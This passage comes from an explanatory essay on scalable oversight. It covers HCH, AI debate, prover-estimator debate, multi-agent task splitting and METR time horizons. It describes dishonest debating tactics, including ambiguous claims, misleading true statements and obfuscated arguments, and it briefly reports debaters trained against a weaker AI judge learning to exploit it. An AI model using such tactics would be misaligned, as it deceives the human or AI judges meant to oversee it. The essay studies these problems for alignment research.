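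Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the experiments were little evidence about HCH because he had expected them to fail. Before anyone played the relay, he guessed that one hard Project Euler problem would take the group more than 50 times as long as it would take him alone. That meant over 250 hours, or 1,500 ten-minute turns, and he thought the group might never solve it. He would have been significantly more optimistic about 30-minute turns.

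Shah also stressed that a few dozen untrained volunteers differ greatly from the system Christiano had in mind. Its designers could work out an elaborate method of cooperation once and use it for every copy of the model, whereas a company has to teach each employee. If each copy asks two subquestions, 100 rounds of training would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ people, or roughly 10³⁰. A tree of that size could use strategies that no human organisation could.

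Wentworth accepted the argument about methods of cooperation, but said that its supporters should then make those methods central to their proposals and test them on people now. He did not accept the argument from size, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and because anyone can defend any idea by supposing that things will change at a scale nobody has observed. Shah is right that a small group's failure doesn't rule out a vast group's success. But then experiments like Ought's could hardly have counted against HCH, and its supporters still need some evidence that larger trees do better. Ought compared one-level trees with two-level trees and found no clear difference.

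## Debate and splitting tasks among AI models, 2020–2026

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. A central part of the method is following a single path through the tree, the shortcut that Ought adopted in 2019. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the two systems take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

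In the transit example, the full tree has 111,111 people. In a debate, a different AI system argues for each design. If the systems disagree about which design is more useful, they go on to argue about ridership, then the ticket gates, and finally how many passengers one station recorded in March. The judge looks up that number. The debate covers six questions, and nobody has to answer the others in the tree.

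The judge can check one path instead of the whole tree only if the honest debater knows where the other debater is wrong. Suppose an argument has a million steps and one of them is false. If the honest debater can always tell which half contains the error, 20 rounds of halving will find it, and the judge has to check only one step. Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with limited computing power could in principle settle problems far too hard for the judge alone. But their proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the error.

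### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Christiano tested debate in 2020 with people as both debaters and judges. Many of their questions were physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a train on a circular track. These were presumably the physics problems Christiano mentioned that year when a reader asked about his forecast.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes several tricks dishonest debaters used and the rules the researchers introduced against them. Some debaters made an ambiguous statement and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent later question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement, which didn't know how the argument had since developed. This is easy with AI systems, but with people it takes some pretending. Other debaters made only true claims that together gave a false impression,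 so the researchers let the opponent challenge whether the claims supported the conclusion.

They had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate in any one step. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody has factored. The honest debater uses a fast test to show that the number has factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number.

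Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would work in practice, because a judge can learn that factoring is much harder than testing. The physics arguments worried them more. To build one, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for it, then repeats this many times. If their answer is wrong, they end up with several substantial false claims to build on, and they need not know which are false.

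Suppose an argument has N steps, exactly one is false, and all of them look equally plausible. A judge who checks one step at random finds the error with probability 1/N. If N is 1,000, the judge must check 900 steps to have a 90% chance of finding it. A debater who knew in each round which half of the remaining steps contained the error would need about ten rounds. The reduction in steps comes entirely from that knowledge, and if the judge can check most of the steps anyway, the debaters may as well write out their whole arguments.

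Honest arguments can look much the same. The researchers had expanded less than half of two honest physics arguments, and each already had around 30 claims. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim to side with the honest debater. Even at that level, if the chances of error are independent, an argument that needs all 30 claims to be true holds up with probability

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74.

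So a debater who says "there is probably a mistake somewhere in there" may be exposing a false argument or attacking a sound one.

Some long arguments are easier to check because their conclusions fail only if many steps are false. If at least a tenth of the steps must be false for the conclusion to fail, 22 random checks have at least a 90% chance of finding a false step when the conclusion is wrong. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust arguments that were short enough to search or robust in this way, but that many important decisions could not be justified by either kind. They thought this limit applied to amplification as well as debate.

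Their explanation recalls Yudkowsky's point about skills that people cannot put into words. Concepts learned from long experience may justify an expert's 90% confidence, even when the expert can't write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same gap for AI systems. An AI's short computation can correspond to a version for human judges that is far too long for the AI to produce. The hope was that the short version could guide the debaters through the long one, but obfuscated arguments are cases where it can't.

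### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the error. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that it is right. The prover then splits the question into a few subclaims and labels the estimate too high, too low or about right. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim. If these imply a different probability for the answer from the estimator's first one, the prover gains points if it predicted the direction of the change and loses points if it got the direction wrong.

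Next, the prover picks one subclaim, and they repeat the steps. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimate was from that judgment. The stakes rise each round, so an honest prover who catches a bad estimate gains more than it lost earlier.

Consider a false argument with ten subclaims, one of which is false, though neither system can tell which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. To keep the example short, suppose that a person can judge whichever subclaim comes up. The prover picks one and says that 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the subclaim is true and the prover gains 0.1, but one time in ten it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average, the prover gains

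0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The older rules required the opponent to name the false subclaim, which it would have failed to do nine times in ten. Here it only has to report honestly that it doesn't know which subclaim is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that a suitable estimator exists for any prover, and that it needs only moderately more computing power. The extra computing power grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each level, so they assume that number is small. Their method for constructing the estimator also uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way.

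The new rules make an honest prover's task harder. If a sound argument needs all ten subclaims, an estimator can reject it while casting only slight doubt on each one. The proof therefore requires arguments to be stable. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For an argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, since a 10% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure.

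Evidence that accumulates is more stable. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. To overturn the majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If they discredit a random quarter, each favourable study has a one in four chance of being discredited and the majority is certain to be overturned, so ρ is 4. The value of ρ affects how long training takes. In a tree with ten subclaims at each split and five splits, picking a path at random finds a single error about once in 10⁵ = 100,000 debates. Training needs on the order of 4⁵ = 1,024 debates to get a useful signal when ρ is 4, and on the order of 100,000 when ρ is 10.

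The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and a revision in July 2026 corrected it. The result still depends on the prover finding at least one stable split whose subclaims it can answer. Some problems may have no such split, and then an honest prover with the right answer loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that a computer proof checker might instead verify mathematical proofs, which can fail because of one bad step. The limitation is more serious for Yudkowsky's cases, because he doubted whether a suitable split exists, and the theorem assumes one.

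### Debates in front of human judges

In experiments in 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading questions. Debate did better in later studies where the debaters could quote from a passage hidden from the judge. Part of the benefit in those studies came from the judge seeing the relevant text. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports smaller gains in areas such as mathematics and coding.

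*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiments, in which 507 people made decisions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

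People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debates, compared with 50% for guessing. When people instead questioned a single AI consultant arguing for one of the statements, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. That group had started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve. The researchers also assigned the consultant its position, even when it was false, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* warns can make consultancy look artificially weak. An earlier experiment on COVID-19 claims, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found people more accurate after a debate than after a consultation.

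AI judges gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance. These results matter because AI models would have to do most of the judging in training, since people are too slow. Carro and colleagues also mention recent work in which training with a weaker AI judge made debaters better at mathematics but taught them to exploit the judge.

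In all of these debates, the debaters argued about one statement for at most 600 words, and the judge decided on that statement itself rather than on a smaller claim split off from it. The experiments are decent evidence that hearing both sides helps people, but they don't test whether a judge who sees one small step can settle a large question.

### A million steps with a known method

Other researchers have split tasks among AI models to get more work done, without a judge. The purest example is *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

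The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each step, the system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these flaws were often signs that the reasoning had gone wrong.

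If a single answer is wrong one time in 1,000, a model working without votes is almost certain to fail within the first 10,000 moves. If the system accepts a move only when it leads by three votes, the chance of accepting a wrong one is about (1/999)³, or one in a billion, in the worst case where all wrong answers agree. The chance of any error over the whole puzzle is then about 0.1%. The system solved the puzzle without an error, although one difficult step took 18 rounds of voting.

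Voting works well against the kind of slip that delayed Ought's longest relay. But votes are easy to count here because two correct answers are identical, which is rarely true of two good research ideas. More importantly, people supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. Meyerson and colleagues did this on purpose, to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it. The calls are much like human transistors, but they are harmless because everyone who runs the system knows what the strategy does.

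### Documents too long for one reader

Zhang and colleagues developed Recursive Language Models in 2025, in which the model itself chooses how to split the task. A language model tends to get worse at combining information from different parts of a very long document when it reads the whole document at once. In a Recursive Language Model, as *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) describes it, the document stays outside the model. The model explores it with code, reads fragments, starts further calls to answer subquestions about them, and adds the answers to a growing record. On OOLONG, a test of reasoning over long documents, this approach still did well at a million tokens (words or parts of words), while models that read everything at once did much worse.

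This is close to Ought's proposal for pointers. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement that is almost the plain HCH tree. Each call receives only the text of its own subproblem and returns only its answer to the caller.

So models can find useful splits without being told, at least when a task is hard because there is a lot of text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, doesn't count such work as long. Its paper *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of searching a ten-million-word text, which many people could easily do in parallel. The paper's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Combining evidence across a document is harder than searching it, but each reader still needs only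 ordinary reading skills and a clear question.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The most impressive result from a group of AI workers is the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The question was whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its AI agents proved that this can happen for a fluid that starts at rest and has a smooth force applied to it. The agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model took 17 more hours to write and verify a version in Lean, a computer proof checker.

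OpenAI's staff made the first split, asking some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down and others to prove that they can. They also set easier problems, including the same question for fluids with no viscosity and no outside force, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other famous problems and gave them this solution to work from. They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and had received help of this kind.

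Agents could send messages to others in their group, so the arrangement resembles strong HCH more than the plain tree. While working on Navier–Stokes, they sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents did all the work, each sent 270 messages on average, about three an hour, and wrote 13 million tokens, as much text as 100 novels. Each agent therefore did far more than a few minutes' work on a question the length of a text message.

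OpenAI does not describe how the agents divided the proof itself. Hundreds of them may each have contributed a lemma, or one may have had the central idea while most of the others explored dead ends. In the second case, the proof would not be an answer to Wentworth's objection.

The origin of the method is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck accepted that the two methods for the full problem were similar but denied any influence. He said OpenAI's model had solved the problem without viscosity by completely different means. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released, though it could not rule out that anonymized data from their use of its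 products had helped improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, the agents still did a great deal of hard mathematics, but the result would be weaker evidence that such a group can come up with the key idea itself.

These agents were very different from Yudkowsky's people, who wake up each morning knowing only arithmetic. Every agent started out knowing advanced mathematics, could look things up in a stored copy of the internet, and could run code, so none had to learn the field from notes. The result shows that a large group can solve a problem that needs new ideas when its members are already experts.

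Checking was also unusually easy because Lean confirms that each small step of a proof follows from earlier ones. People can therefore trust the conclusion without following the argument, provided that the formal statement matches the original question. Few other research questions have a checker like this, and there is none for a city's transit plan.

### Single models and longer tasks

While these groups grew, individual models became able to do much longer tasks on their own. METR measures this with a time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*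 that models were still improving rapidly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were getting harder to measure.

Sixteen hours is 64 of Ought's 15-minute turns, or 96 of the ten-minute turns in its relay. A model that can do a task that long alone keeps its own record of what it has tried, so nobody needs to divide the work or write notes for a stranger. The comparison slightly favors the models, because METR's tasks are self-contained and the people it timed were new to them. An experienced employee who knew the project might need much less time.

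The original reason for short tasks was that people could not supply enough long demonstrations. Developers have largely avoided this problem in coding and mathematics by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when an automatic check shows that its answer is right. They no longer need thousands of examples of people splitting up such problems. HCH is therefore less necessary for building capable systems, at least where automatic checks exist.

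Progress has been slower on tasks whose results are hard to verify. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Christiano wanted a tree of human judgment for questions like these. When a model does the equivalent of two days' work on one of them, the person deciding whether to trust the answer still can't check that work in 15 minutes.
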